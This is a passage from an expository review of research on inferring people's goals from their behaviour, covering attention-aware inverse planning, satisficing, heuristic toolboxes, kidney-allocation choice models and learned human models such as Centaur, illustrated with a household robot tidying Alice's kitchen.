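Here π_c is the best plan for the room as pictured, U(π_c) is that plan's score in the real room, and |c| is the number of things in the picture. The couch belongs in the picture only if leaving it out would lower the plan's score by more than one point.

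To test the theory, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. The obstacles were in full view throughout, but people were more aware of the ones the theory predicts they would include in their mental picture of the maze. In a later experiment, people saw two places and had to say which had held an obstacle. The theory predicted both how accurate and how confident they were. These results are about attention and memory, though, and a robot would have to work out from a person's actions what she had noticed.

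### The driver who overlooks the ice

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, run the theory backwards in this way. *Attention-aware inverse planning* means inferring from people's actions which things they tend to notice or overlook. A driver from North Dakota may have learned to look out for ice, while one from southern California may have learned to ignore it. Banerjee and colleagues add such habits to value-guided construal as a bias, H. On a road in state s, the driver adopts a picture C with probability

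P(C | s) ∝ exp(VOR(s, C) + H(s, C))

and then drives as though nothing else were there. H adds an amount λ_ice for each ice patch in the picture, λ_cone for each traffic cone and λ_parked for each parked car. A negative λ_ice is a tendency to overlook ice.

In the simulated grid, a driver gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. On ice, the car slips sideways with probability 0.4. In the example, a driver with unlimited attention steers round both ice patches. A driver with a λ_ice of −10 crosses one patch but avoids the other, and a driver with a λ_ice of −100 crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

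A simplified calculation shows how a moderate bias can have such a selective effect. Suppose one patch of ice lies between cones and another between parked cars. The driver has noticed the cones and the cars, and she loses almost no points by steering round ice. If she overlooks the ice between the cones, she loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average. If she overlooks the ice between the cars, she loses 0.4 × 200 = 80 points on average, because a crash also loses her the 100 points for the goal. After subtracting one point for attention and 10 for the bias, noticing the ice scores −7 between the cones and 69 between the cars. She therefore notices the ice between the cones about once in 1,100 trips and the ice between the cars practically always. With a bias of −100, the scores are −97 and −21, and she notices neither patch.

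To estimate the biases from a recorded drive ζ, Banerjee and colleagues look for the values of λ that make the drive most probable:

P(ζ | λ) = Σ P(C | s₁, λ) · Π π_C(aₜ | sₜ)

The sum is over all the pictures the driver might have had in mind at the start, and the product is over the steps of the drive. RLSP's likelihood has a similar form, but it sums over what the person might have done. Here the observer has watched everything the driver did, so the sum is over what she might have been thinking of.

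Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with biases between −50 and 50 and gave the algorithm 125 drives by each. It recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but those for parked cars less accurately. Parked cars are so dangerous that value-guided construal makes drivers notice them almost whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on their driving. The same would presumably hold in a kitchen, where Alice's habits of attention would affect where she leaves the teaspoons but not the sharp knives.

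Banerjee and colleagues tested whether ordinary IRL could find a reward function that reproduced the behaviour, even if the explanation was wrong. They used 100 drives by a driver who tended to overlook ice. They gave IRL the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice between cones. It could also adjust the driver's noise, the rate of completely random actions and how much future rewards counted. The best fit was still poor. The real driver crossed the two patches between the cones about equally often, while the fitted one crossed the first, largely avoided the second, drove more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal.

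The likely reason is that the driver in the IRL model knows that ice is slippery. She will cross it only if the bonus makes up for the risk, and the risk depends on what surrounds each patch. The real driver treats both patches as ordinary road. A separate bonus for each patch might have fitted better, but it would not help predict how she drives on another icy road. Banerjee and colleagues searched for a road on which IRL would fail, so the result shows that a fitted reward can fail to replace a model of attention, but not how often this happens.

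They also applied the method to ten real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. The other cars moved as recorded, but a trained reinforcement learning agent drove the car under study and could see only one other vehicle at a time. From about 12 minutes of driving, the algorithm could recover three biases, such as a tendency to watch approaching vehicles. In both sets of tests, the algorithm analysed behaviour simulated from the same model it assumed, and it knew the true reward. The tests therefore show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but not that it would find the biases of a human driver. A human may also notice new things along the way, whereas the simulated drivers keep one picture of the scene for the whole trip.

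### A bakery behind an unlocked door

A household robot doesn't know the reward. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) infer the reward and the person's picture of the world together. In their example, a woman also called Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. But the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building, and she doesn't realise the building is unlocked. She gets her coffee at the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she likes fast food.

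The remedy is to apply Bayes' rule to both unknowns at once:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

where R is the reward function, ζ is the observed route and T̃ is how the person thinks the town works. Suppose the observer follows Alice through three towns. In one, the bakery is on the street, and she goes there. In the other two it is in a courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant. If she thinks she can reach both, she picks the one she prefers 95% of the time. The probabilities of what the observer saw are then

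| | Knows about the doors | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Prefers fast food | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

An observer who considers only the column in which she knows about the doors will favour fast food by 19 to 1, but one who gives the two columns even odds will favour the bakery by 10 to 1. Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes with two goals and easily missed gaps in the obstacles. When the traveller hadn't noticed the gaps, standard IRL assigned high probability to the wrong goal. Joint inference identified the preferred goal, even though the traveller had reached it in only one maze out of three.

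Rane and colleagues also give an upper bound on the difference between the two methods' results. The bound is proportional to the largest reward, to the mismatch between the real task and the person's picture of it, and to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises this last factor from 90 to 9,900. In the worst case, then, misjudging what someone has noticed changes the results far more when distant consequences matter.

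People are fairly good at this inference. Rane and colleagues showed 100 people the routes of four simulated travellers through three mazes and asked which goal each traveller preferred. When a traveller had missed the gaps and preferred the goal behind them, 70% of people answered correctly, compared with 98% or 99% for the other three travellers. The joint model's answers correlated with people's at 0.97 and those of standard IRL at 0.76, though each correlation is based on only four data points. The instructions, reproduced in an earlier version of the paper (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), also told participants that travellers might not be paying attention to the gaps and would always choose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can allow for what someone has overlooked when told that this might happen, but not that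 they do so unprompted.

The earlier version includes more everyday cases. If people do not know that they qualify for financial support, their failure to apply does not show that they don't want it. The same reasoning applies to an employee who keeps her retirement plan because she has never realised that she can change it. But an algorithm can account for this explanation only if somebody has specified what she might have missed. Rane and colleagues wrote the two possible pictures into theirs by hand, and they acknowledge that such a simple model would clearly be insufficient in the real world, which has countless more features.

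### Short plans and faulty memories

People can also see everything relevant but lack the time to think it through. *Modeling boundedly rational agents with latent inference budgets* (2023), by Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, attributes apparent irrationality to a limit on how much inference a person can do. If Alice thinks only one step ahead, she may put a big pan in the first free cupboard and later find that the casserole dish fits nowhere else. A robot that assumed she had planned the whole kitchen would infer that she wanted the pan there and did not mind leaving the casserole dish out.

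*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a limit on memory instead. Its example is a person who looks for her phone in several very unlikely places because she has forgotten when she last used it. In the model, her actions are noisily optimal given her beliefs, but she forms those beliefs from a faulty record of what she saw. In the paper's simulations, people had to look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching end of a corridor, with a fixed chance θ of forgetting each sighting at every step. With perfect memory, the simulated person glanced at the object and left. At a θ of 0.4 she looked for longer, at 0.7 she went back to check, and at 1 she guessed without looking.

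Given the task, the reward and the form of the forgetting, an algorithm estimated θ from 100 steps with an average error of about 0.01. After only a few steps, it could still confuse a θ of 0.4 with one of 0.6, because both can lead to the same actions. An assistant trained to use these estimates mostly left people with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful where to go. An assistant that took the return trips as a sign that the person liked the room would have had no reason to remind her of anything. All of these people were simulated, as the drivers were.

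### Is this optimisation by the back door?

Supporters of ecological rationality study many of the same heuristics but reject this way of explaining them. Binz and colleagues report an objection that Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd made in 1999. To stop thinking at the best moment, a person has to know when more thought stops being worth the effort, and working that out can take at least as much thought as solving the original problem. The theory would then replace one impossible calculation with another. In value-guided construal, for example, a maze with seven obstacles has 2⁷ = 128 possible pictures. To find the best one directly, a person would have to make a plan for each and work out how it would turn out in the real maze. Making one plan with all seven obstacles in it would be much easier.

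The usual reply is that nobody works out the best heuristic on the spot. Callaway and colleagues point out that the best action depends on the current game, while the best heuristic depends on the whole setting, so a person can learn the heuristic from other games. In their analysis, a simple learning model did as well as the one that optimised. Binz and colleagues attribute the optimisation to evolution or long experience and assume that people already have suitable strategies when they face a new problem. As this assumption predicts, people in their experiments got better within a problem but not from one problem to the next.

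This answer is reasonable for rules that people use repeatedly. It is less convincing for construals, because the mazes were new each time and people had to decide again what to leave out. Ho and colleagues deliberately leave open how people find a good construal. Krueger and colleagues accept that perfect resource rationality is almost certainly out of reach and use it as a standard for judging people's decisions. But people miss that standard by 43% of the points, which makes it a doubtful model of them. A robot that assumed people met it would mistake the shortfall for a preference.

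The theory may also be flexible enough to fit anything. If people click less than they should, a researcher can add a hidden cost per click and raise it until the model clicks as little as they do. A cost of thinking could then protect the theory from contrary evidence, just as the defender of the noisy-optimal model, discussed earlier, could add a term to the reward for each surprise. The researcher can also choose the kind of cost, which may be based on the number of clicks, bits or objects.

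Assumed costs of thinking are testable only if they stay the same when the setting changes. Callaway and colleagues therefore used a single set of costs for the friendly and hostile games and computed the best heuristics for each. Their model predicted the most common choice 88% of the time, compared with 80% for a standard model in which players reason about each other's reasoning. Its predictions for later games were almost as accurate as those of a version fitted freely to each setting. This is good evidence against the charge, but the costs were estimated from data on both settings. Estimating them in one setting and predicting choices in the other would be a harder test. Newell, Weston and Shanks made the same complaint about the list of heuristics, warning that a theory that cannot predict which rule people will use is almost unfalsifiable. Resource rationality at least makes a definite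 prediction once the costs are fixed.

### From an experiment to a kitchen

Resource rationality does best at predicting what changes in a new setting. A robot using it can predict that Alice will think harder when the dishes are more valuable, which neither a fixed rule nor a fixed level of noise would imply. The theory is less precise about when her behaviour will change. When the dishwasher moves, the best rule for her old kitchen differs from the best rule for her new one, and the formula doesn't specify how long the old kitchen still counts as her setting. The experiment with games doesn't settle this either, because people carried rules over into a few unfamiliar games while still playing mostly familiar ones.

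The evidence on individual people is mixed. Binz and colleagues matched the behaviour of nearly everyone in their small samples. Callaway and colleagues predicted how choices would be distributed across a group. Krueger and colleagues found roughly the right mix of strategies in each version of the task, but people often used the wrong one on a given occasion.

The formula also keeps what a person wants separate from the rule she follows, as a human model should, but a robot can learn from her choice of rule only how the two terms compare. If Alice uses the nearest-cupboard rule, the robot can infer that the two extra points she would gain by weighing the cues matter less to her than the three extra points of thought this would require. She may care little about where the dishes go, or care a great deal but be exhausted. The studies by Krueger, Callaway and Binz and their colleagues did not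 face this ambiguity because the researchers set the rewards themselves. Only Rane and colleagues inferred a reward, and they had just two goals and two pictures to choose between.

All these methods observe a series of choices or a whole route, and none has been applied to a room that people have left. To extend RLSP in this way, an algorithm would have to add up the pictures as well as the pasts:

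p(s | θ) = Σ P(C | θ) · p(s | θ, C)

where p(s | θ, C) is RLSP's sum over pasts for a person who plans with the picture C. A room with 20 objects has more than a million possible pictures, each with its own plan and its own sum over pasts. The algorithm would also lose its best evidence. A detour round a building shows that Alice has not noticed the door, but her final position may not.

Allowing for inattention would change how a robot interprets damage more than how it interprets intact objects. In the earlier case, Alice crosses the room ten times, choosing between two routes, and would lose five points by breaking the vase. If she cares about the vase and always has it in mind, the chance that it ends up broken is 6.5%, compared with 99.9% if she is indifferent to it. A broken vase then favours indifference by about 15 to 1. If people who care about a vase have a 50% chance of overlooking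 it for all ten crossings, those odds fall to less than 2 to 1. An intact vase remains strong evidence that she cares, at about 480 to 1 instead of more than 900 to 1.

How often people overlook what they care about is therefore crucial, and the two theories of construal differ on it. In value-guided construal without biases, Alice is likely to overlook the vase only if it matters little to her, so her inattention is evidence of what she wants. In the bakery example, though, she overlooks the door to the place she likes best, so a robot cannot infer her wishes from what she overlooks. To infer from a broken vase how much Alice cared about it, the robot would have to know which kind of oversight had occurred.

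## Can the inference be built on the rules themselves?

Instead of deriving Alice's rule from the cost of thinking, an observer can start with a set of candidate rules and work out how well each one explains the room. The likelihood of a state s then becomes

p(s | θ, e) = Σ P(h | θ, e) · p(s | h, θ)

where the sum runs over the rules h in the set, and e is the setting. P(h | θ, e) is the probability that someone with goals θ follows rule h in that setting. The last term is the probability that following the rule leaves the room as the observer finds it. This is RLSP's sum over possible pasts, except that the rule chooses each action in place of the noisy-optimal policy. That policy can stay in the set as one candidate among others, as it did for Alice's mugs.

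Psychologists use a sum of the same form to find out which rules people follow in experiments. *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models* (Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, 2013) multiplies the likelihood of a person's choices under each strategy by a weight for that strategy and adds up the results. Each strategy also has a probability ε of producing a random choice, so one inconsistent choice does not rule the strategy out. Psychologists can estimate the weights from repeated choices, but a robot that sees only one room has to get them from another source.

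### Where a goal can enter a rule

Alice's nearest-cupboard rule meant she would put the mugs in the same place whatever she wanted, so the robot could learn nothing about her goals from it. Other rules depend on goals in one of three places.

An observer can infer part of the order in which a person considers cues. Suppose Alice uses take-the-best to place her serving dish, and puts it in a drawer that is close to the table and easy to reach rather than in the cupboard that holds similar things. She must have considered closeness or reach before similarity. The observer learns nothing about how she ranks the cues she never got to.

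A goal can also set the level that counts as good enough. Suppose four cupboards stand in a row with the kettle at the right-hand end. From left to right, they are four, three, two and one steps from the kettle, and the biscuit tin is in the third. Alice may want biscuits within two steps of her tea, or at least two steps away to snack less, or she may not care. She opens the cupboards in order and uses the first that is good enough, but 10% of the time she picks one at random. The table gives the probability of finding the tin in the third cupboard. The last column is for a noisy-optimal Alice with β = 1, who gains or loses one point per step.

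| What Alice wants | Opens from the left | Opens from the right | Either direction equally likely | Noisy-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuits near the kettle | 92.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 24% |
| Biscuits away from the kettle | 2.5% | 92.5% | 47.5% | 9% |
| Does not care | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25% |

The noisy-optimal observer thinks Alice is slightly more likely to be indifferent than to want the biscuits near the kettle, because if she wanted them there, she should have used the fourth cupboard. An observer who knows that Alice satisfices can be fairly sure that she cares where the biscuits go, since she passed over at least one cupboard. But without knowing where she started, this observer can't tell whether she wants them close to the kettle or far from it.

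Finally, a goal can affect which rule a person uses. The mug calculation assumed that Alice was equally likely to follow the nearest-cupboard rule whatever she wanted. If she follows it 30% of the time when she cares where the mugs go and 70% of the time when she doesn't, the odds reverse, and six mugs in the nearest cupboard favour indifference by about 1.5 to 1.

### What a satisficer's choices reveal

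Economists have worked out exactly when a satisficer's choices reveal what she prefers. *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2012) gives an example in which someone repeatedly chooses from two or three of the options a, b and c, which always appear in alphabetical order. On Mondays she takes c if it is available and otherwise a. On Fridays she takes a if it is available and otherwise c. An observer who accepts only preferences that hold on both days cannot rank a and c.

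If she is a satisficer whose standard varies from day to day, her choices fit only the ranking c, then a, then b. On Mondays she passes over a and b to reach c, so only c meets her standard and she must prefer it to the other two. When c is missing, nothing is good enough, so she goes back to the better of the two, which is a. On Fridays her standard is lower, and she takes a because it is the first option that meets it.

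This works because her standard was high on one of the days. Rubinstein and Salant prove that, for a satisficer who can go back to earlier options, the choices determine a full ranking only if, on some occasion, the option she would take first appears later than the one she would take second. If everything is good enough, she takes whatever comes first, and her choices reflect only the order of presentation. They also show how much the inferred ranking depends on the assumed process. In another example, a person ranks b above a on both occasions, but every ranking compatible with the assumed kind of mistake puts a above b.

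An experiment shows that real people's standards also depend on the setting. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin had 76 students choose among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions. The computer paid whatever amount a student had selected at a random moment, so students had a reason to switch whenever they found a better one. For 68 of them, the switches were consistent with examining one option at a time. A single standard for each version of the task matched about 86% of their decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short and 78% when they were long, compared with 50% expected by chance.

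With short sums, the estimated standard rose from $9.54 for 10 options to $15.54 for 40. The students wanted money in every version, and in the researchers' model of optimal search the best standard does not depend on the number of options. A robot that interpreted the higher standard as a stronger desire for money would therefore be wrong. To infer a goal from what someone finds good enough, it has to account for how standards shift between settings.

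The other difficulty is the order of search. Caplin and colleagues note that satisficing has testable consequences for final choices only if that order never changes, and only 53% of the students reliably searched from the top of the screen to the bottom. Caplin and Dean (2008) argue that a simple model can explain any final choices. For instance, an observer can suppose that every option was good enough and that the person took the first one she looked at. The experiment avoided this problem by recording people's provisional selections, but a tidy kitchen contains no record of them.

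### Planners with a named bias

AI researchers first moved away from random error by adding specific biases to a model of a person who otherwise plans well. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) combined false beliefs with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward delayed by d days is multiplied by a factor such as 1/(1 + d). Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow. She prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

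In their simulated town, a diner who doesn't foresee this sets out for a vegetarian café, comes to a donut shop on the way and goes in. A diner who does foresee it takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The algorithm uses Bayes' rule to infer preferences, beliefs, discounting and random noise together. Given two trips on which a diner ate donuts and a third on which she reached the café by the long route, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. When the model left out this kind of discounting, the algorithm inferred that she preferred donuts and attributed the detour to noise.

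Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café. The 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 61%, which includes an even split. The comparison also measures agreement with human judges, not whether the judges were right. In another experiment, people wrote their own explanations of a single trip. According to both the participants and the model, false beliefs and ordinary preferences explained the trip better than temptation did. For example, one participant suggested that the diner did not know about a closer donut shop.

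Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, instead gives the person two reward functions. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slow and reflective. The person chooses the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = r₂(a) − ψ · (r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' rewards, a* is the action system 1 likes best, and ψ is the cost of self-control. Suppose a donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 and 1. The donut then scores −1 and the smoothie scores 1 − ψ. If ψ is 3, the person eats the donut, although her reflective system would rather she didn't.

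In a grid with one donut and one smoothie, Peysakhovich simulated 50 walks from each starting square. Ordinary IRL inferred that the walkers liked donuts, because those who started close to the donut ate it. IRL with the correct two-system model inferred that only system 1 liked them. In one version of the two-system model, system 1 wrongly expects to get its way later, and in the other it knows that it may not. Applying the first version to walkers of the second kind led to the same error as ordinary IRL, but applying the second version to walkers of the first kind still gave the right order of preferences. An observer can therefore identify the right kind of bias and still infer the wrong goal. The method also assumes that system 2 holds the person's true goal, which an observer cannot learn from the walks.

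The people in these models have one or two named biases but still plan several steps ahead. The mathematics does not require this planning. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) defines a planner as any procedure that turns a set of parameters into behaviour, and inference as recovering the parameters from the behaviour. Its list of planners includes plain decision rules, although its worked example is a planner with limited rationality.

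### Who should get the kidney?

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to learn the rules people use to make choices about values. It builds on interviews in which people described how they would decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, and some simply counted the features in favour of each patient.

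The model has two stages. The person first edits each feature, for example by ignoring it, turning it into a yes or no, or giving less weight to each further year of life. She then adds up the edited features and compares the totals:

P(A over B) = σ(Σ gᵢ(Aᵢ) − Σ gᵢ(Bᵢ))

Here gᵢ is the editing rule for feature i, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a probability. The rule for one feature may depend on another feature's value.

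Cousins and colleagues derive this form from axioms, which in plain words are:

- Swapping the order in which the two patients appear makes no difference.
- The probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities for A against B and B against C.
- For any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there could be another patient whom the person would pass over with that probability. This is a technical condition.
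- The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone. A weaker version makes an exception for features that affect how the person edits the others.

The first three axioms imply that each patient has a single score, and the fourth implies that this score is a sum of edited features. If the editing rules are linear and σ is the logistic function, the model becomes ordinary logistic regression.

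The data came from two earlier studies, in which 15 and 40 people judged pairs of patients over ten days. After exclusions, about 383 choices per person remained in the first study and 330 in the second. Patients in the first study differed in dependants, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and past crimes. Those in the second differed in elderly dependants, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. Cousins and colleagues fitted their models separately to 70% of each person's choices and predicted the rest.

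They also programmed five artificial decision makers, each of which made 1,000 choices. The first gave a patient one point each for gaining more years of life than the other patient, having any dependants and having waited more than six years, with some random noise. Two went through the features in order, as in take-the-best. Another mixed points with diminishing returns, and the last simply tallied.

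| Model | Study one | Study two | Artificial decision makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Support vector machine | 89% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the gain over logistic regression is zero in one study and one percentage point in the other, far less than the variation between individuals. The gain is larger for the artificial decision makers, but they used the sort of rules that the model was designed to find.

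The main benefit is a readable account of the rule. For one participant, P4, the two-stage model was 78% accurate and logistic regression 76%. Both showed that P4 cared most about dependants and alcohol and mostly ignored crimes. Only the two-stage model showed that a patient's first dependant mattered far more to P4 than the second, and that P4 considered the years of life gained only if a patient had no dependants. For the first artificial decision maker, the two-stage model recovered the thresholds the researchers had programmed. They could not check the account of P4 this way, and they have yet to test whether users understand or trust these accounts.

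The axioms also exclude one of the heuristics that inspired the model. Suppose that three patients score (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) on three features. Someone who tallies prefers the second to the first, the third to the second and the first to the third, so no single score can represent her choices. This is probably why the two-stage model beat its rivals for every artificial decision maker except the pure tallier. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people depart from the ideal their axioms describe.

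A more basic limitation is that choices alone may not show whether a rule is a shortcut or part of a person's goals. When σ is the logistic curve, the formula is the noisy-optimal model for two options, with the sum of edited features as the reward. P4 would make the same choices whether the threshold was a shortcut to save effort or reflected a belief that any parent deserves the same priority.

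### Can a large enough set of rules explain anything?

A set of rules can be as hard to refute as a reward function that gets a new term for every surprise. Andreas Glöckner and colleagues complained in 2010 that new strategies can be added to a toolbox without limit. Scheibehenne and colleagues call this problem strategy sprawl. In the extreme case, a researcher assumes a different strategy for each person and occasion and always gets an excellent fit.

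Their reply is to judge a set of rules by its average performance rather than by its best-fitting member. They compute the probability of the data under each rule and parameter value, then average these probabilities, weighting each by the prior probability of that rule and value. The ratio of two models' averages, the *Bayes factor*, indicates how far the data favour one model over the other.

Alice's kitchen illustrates how this penalises a large set of rules. Her six mugs can be arranged in four cupboards in 4⁶ = 4,096 ways. A set with a separate rule for each arrangement can explain any of them perfectly, but if the rules are equally likely beforehand, the set gives each arrangement a probability of only 1 in 4,096, the same as random placement. The nearest-cupboard rule gives the observed arrangement a probability of 53%, which is about 2,200 times its probability under the large set.

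The penalty works only if the researcher chooses the set of rules before looking at the room, because someone who looks first can add the one rule that fits without being penalized. The penalty also doesn't help much when a short rule and a simple wish predict the same arrangement, which is the more common problem in a kitchen.

To build the inference on the rules, the observer needs to know how common each rule is. Experiments can supply starting values, but most of Banavar and Bansak's participants changed strategy between topics. Shares measured on immigration or climate policy are therefore a poor guide to how people arrange cupboards, and researchers would have to measure that directly. Even then, a list of known heuristics may leave much unexplained. *What's in the Adaptive Toolbox and How Do People Choose From It* (2019) concedes that models of heuristics "cannot predict people's choices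 very accurately", and proposes that people choose adaptively among several heuristics.

A language model can now write the candidate rules, which removes the need for a fixed list but makes it easier for the set of rules to sprawl. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang et al., 2025) introduces ROTE, a method that uses a language model to generate many short Python programs that could explain someone's observed behaviour, then weights them by Bayes' rule. Each program gives probability 1 − ε to the action it predicts and divides the rest among the other actions. Shorter programs have higher prior probability, which again discourages tailor-made rules. For example, "Put each mug in the nearest cupboard with room" takes less code than a list of six mugs and their places.

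In one household example, a robot picks up a toy, and ROTE cannot yet distinguish between a program for clearing the bedroom and one for moving toys to the living-room chairs. It selects the second program once the robot puts the toy on a chair. In grid worlds and a household simulator, ROTE predicted behaviour up to 50% better than rival methods, and it matched human accuracy in predicting what people would do in a grid world. However, ROTE is fast because it leaves out goals, so it can predict that the next toy will go on a chair but not whether anyone would mind if it went in a box.

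### From choices to a room

Rule-based models predict individual people well in a familiar setting, but the kidney data show that a plain weighted sum can do equally well. Rule-based models have a clearer advantage in a new setting, because a rule is a procedure that an observer can apply to a kitchen it has never seen. But the rules don't determine how likely Alice is to keep using the same rule, or the same standard. Cousins and colleagues tested their model only on further pairs of the same kind, and the students' standards for money shifted with the number of options. Setting the weights P(h | θ, e) therefore requires a separate theory, such as strategy selection learning or resource rationality.

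The likelihood given at the start formally separates goals from rules, but someone has to specify where the goal enters each rule. The two-stage kidney model merges goals and rules in its editing rules, while Peysakhovich's model separates them by assuming that one system's reward is the real one.

All of these methods learn from choices or actions, not from a single state. In the kidney studies, the researchers knew both options in every pair and had hundreds of decisions from each person. Applying a set of rules to a room would have one advantage over RLSP, since simple rules need no planning and a computer can run them forwards with little computation. Six different dishes can go into the cupboards in 720 orders, few enough to try them all. How Alice searches is harder to work out. A robot that had found the biscuit tin in the third cupboard might then see her open the cupboards from the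 left once. If she always does so, the odds that she wants her biscuits near the kettle and not away from it would rise from even to 37 to 1.

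## Can a model of people be learned from data instead of assumed?

Every human model described so far includes a part that researchers wrote by hand, such as a formula for noise, a penalty for thinking or a list of rules. Deep RLSP learns its features and backward models from data, but it still assumes the noisy-optimal model of the person. An alternative is to train a neural network on a large amount of human behaviour to predict how people act. Researchers would then not have to list people's heuristics, because the data would already reflect whatever rules people follow.

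### A network in place of a theory

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people. Their motivating example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks and still finishes late. The noisy-optimal model cannot tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A program that knew people tend to underestimate such tasks could correct for this, but nobody has a complete list of human biases. The researchers therefore trained a network to stand in for the whole *planner*, the procedure by which a person gets from a goal to actions:

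policy = f(w, r; φ)

Here w describes the surroundings and how actions work in them, r is the reward function, and φ denotes the network's parameters. If r is known, training adjusts φ until the network's policy matches the person's. If φ is known, the same kind of training adjusts r instead, which is IRL with a learned human model.

A proof from 2018 shows that when a person's planner and reward are both unknown, no amount of behaviour can determine both without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues tried two procedures. The first assumes that the observer knows what the person wanted in some tasks. It learned the planner from 7,000 such tasks and then inferred the reward in 1,000 others. The second assumes that the person is close to optimal. It trained the planner to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

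Both procedures also assume that a person plans the same way in all tasks that are similar enough. The researchers call this a strong assumption, since people may use different heuristics for different kinds of task. Most of Banavar and Bansak's participants changed strategy between topics, which suggests that this concern is justified.

The simulated people moved around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation or misjudged risks, and each type also had a version with random noise. A robot then planned with the inferred reward, and its score was the reward it earned as a percentage of the maximum possible. Averaged over all twelve types, the robot scored 90% when the network had learned from known rewards and 86% when it had started from near-optimality. The robot scored 80% when the same network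 had learned to imitate noisy-optimal agents instead of the person, and 67% when it had learned to imitate optimal ones.

So learning the planner was better than assuming the wrong one, as long as a network did the planning in both cases. But the network planned badly. Replacing it with an exact planning calculation raised the score for the perfect planner to 98%. For biased people without noise, the exact calculation scored between 88% and 99%, although it included none of their biases. Shah and colleagues conclude that approximate planning reduces accuracy far more than learning the bias improves it. Their figures support this only for people without noise. For noisy people, the exact calculation scored as little as 9%, and its average over all twelve types was 72%, below both learning procedures.

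The more important result for preference learning is in the paper's appendix. The researchers also measured how well each method predicted a person's moves after the walls of the grid had changed. These are the figures for the person who planned perfectly:

| Planner used for inference | Reward earned by the robot | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 98% | 26% |
| Network, started from near-optimality | 89% | 64% |
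| Network, trained on known rewards | 87% | 62% |
| Network, no starting assumption | 3% | 72% |

(The paper's text gives 86% instead of 89% for the second row.) The network with no starting assumption predicted the person best but learned almost nothing about what she wanted. Training had adjusted the planner and the rewards to fit each other, but nothing required either to be correct. For example, a planner that heads for squares with low numbers, paired with a reward function whose signs are all reversed, makes exactly the same predictions as the correct pair. A robot that maximised this reward would do the worst thing possible. So good predictions, even in a changed room, are not enough to show that a method has found a person's goal.

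### Ten million choices

These people were simulated, and a household could not supply thousands of solved tasks from one person. Later work pools choices from many real people and leaves out the reward function. Binz, Akata and colleagues presented Centaur, the best-known model of this kind, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They rewrote 160 psychological experiments as plain text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, covers 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices, which took five days on a single graphics processor.

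The researchers tested Centaur on people who were not in its training data and on three kinds of unfamiliar task. They measured accuracy by log-likelihood. The table converts this into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to people's actual responses. The specialised models are theories psychologists had built for the particular task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without extra training | Specialised model |
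|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A third option added to a two-option task | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | none available |

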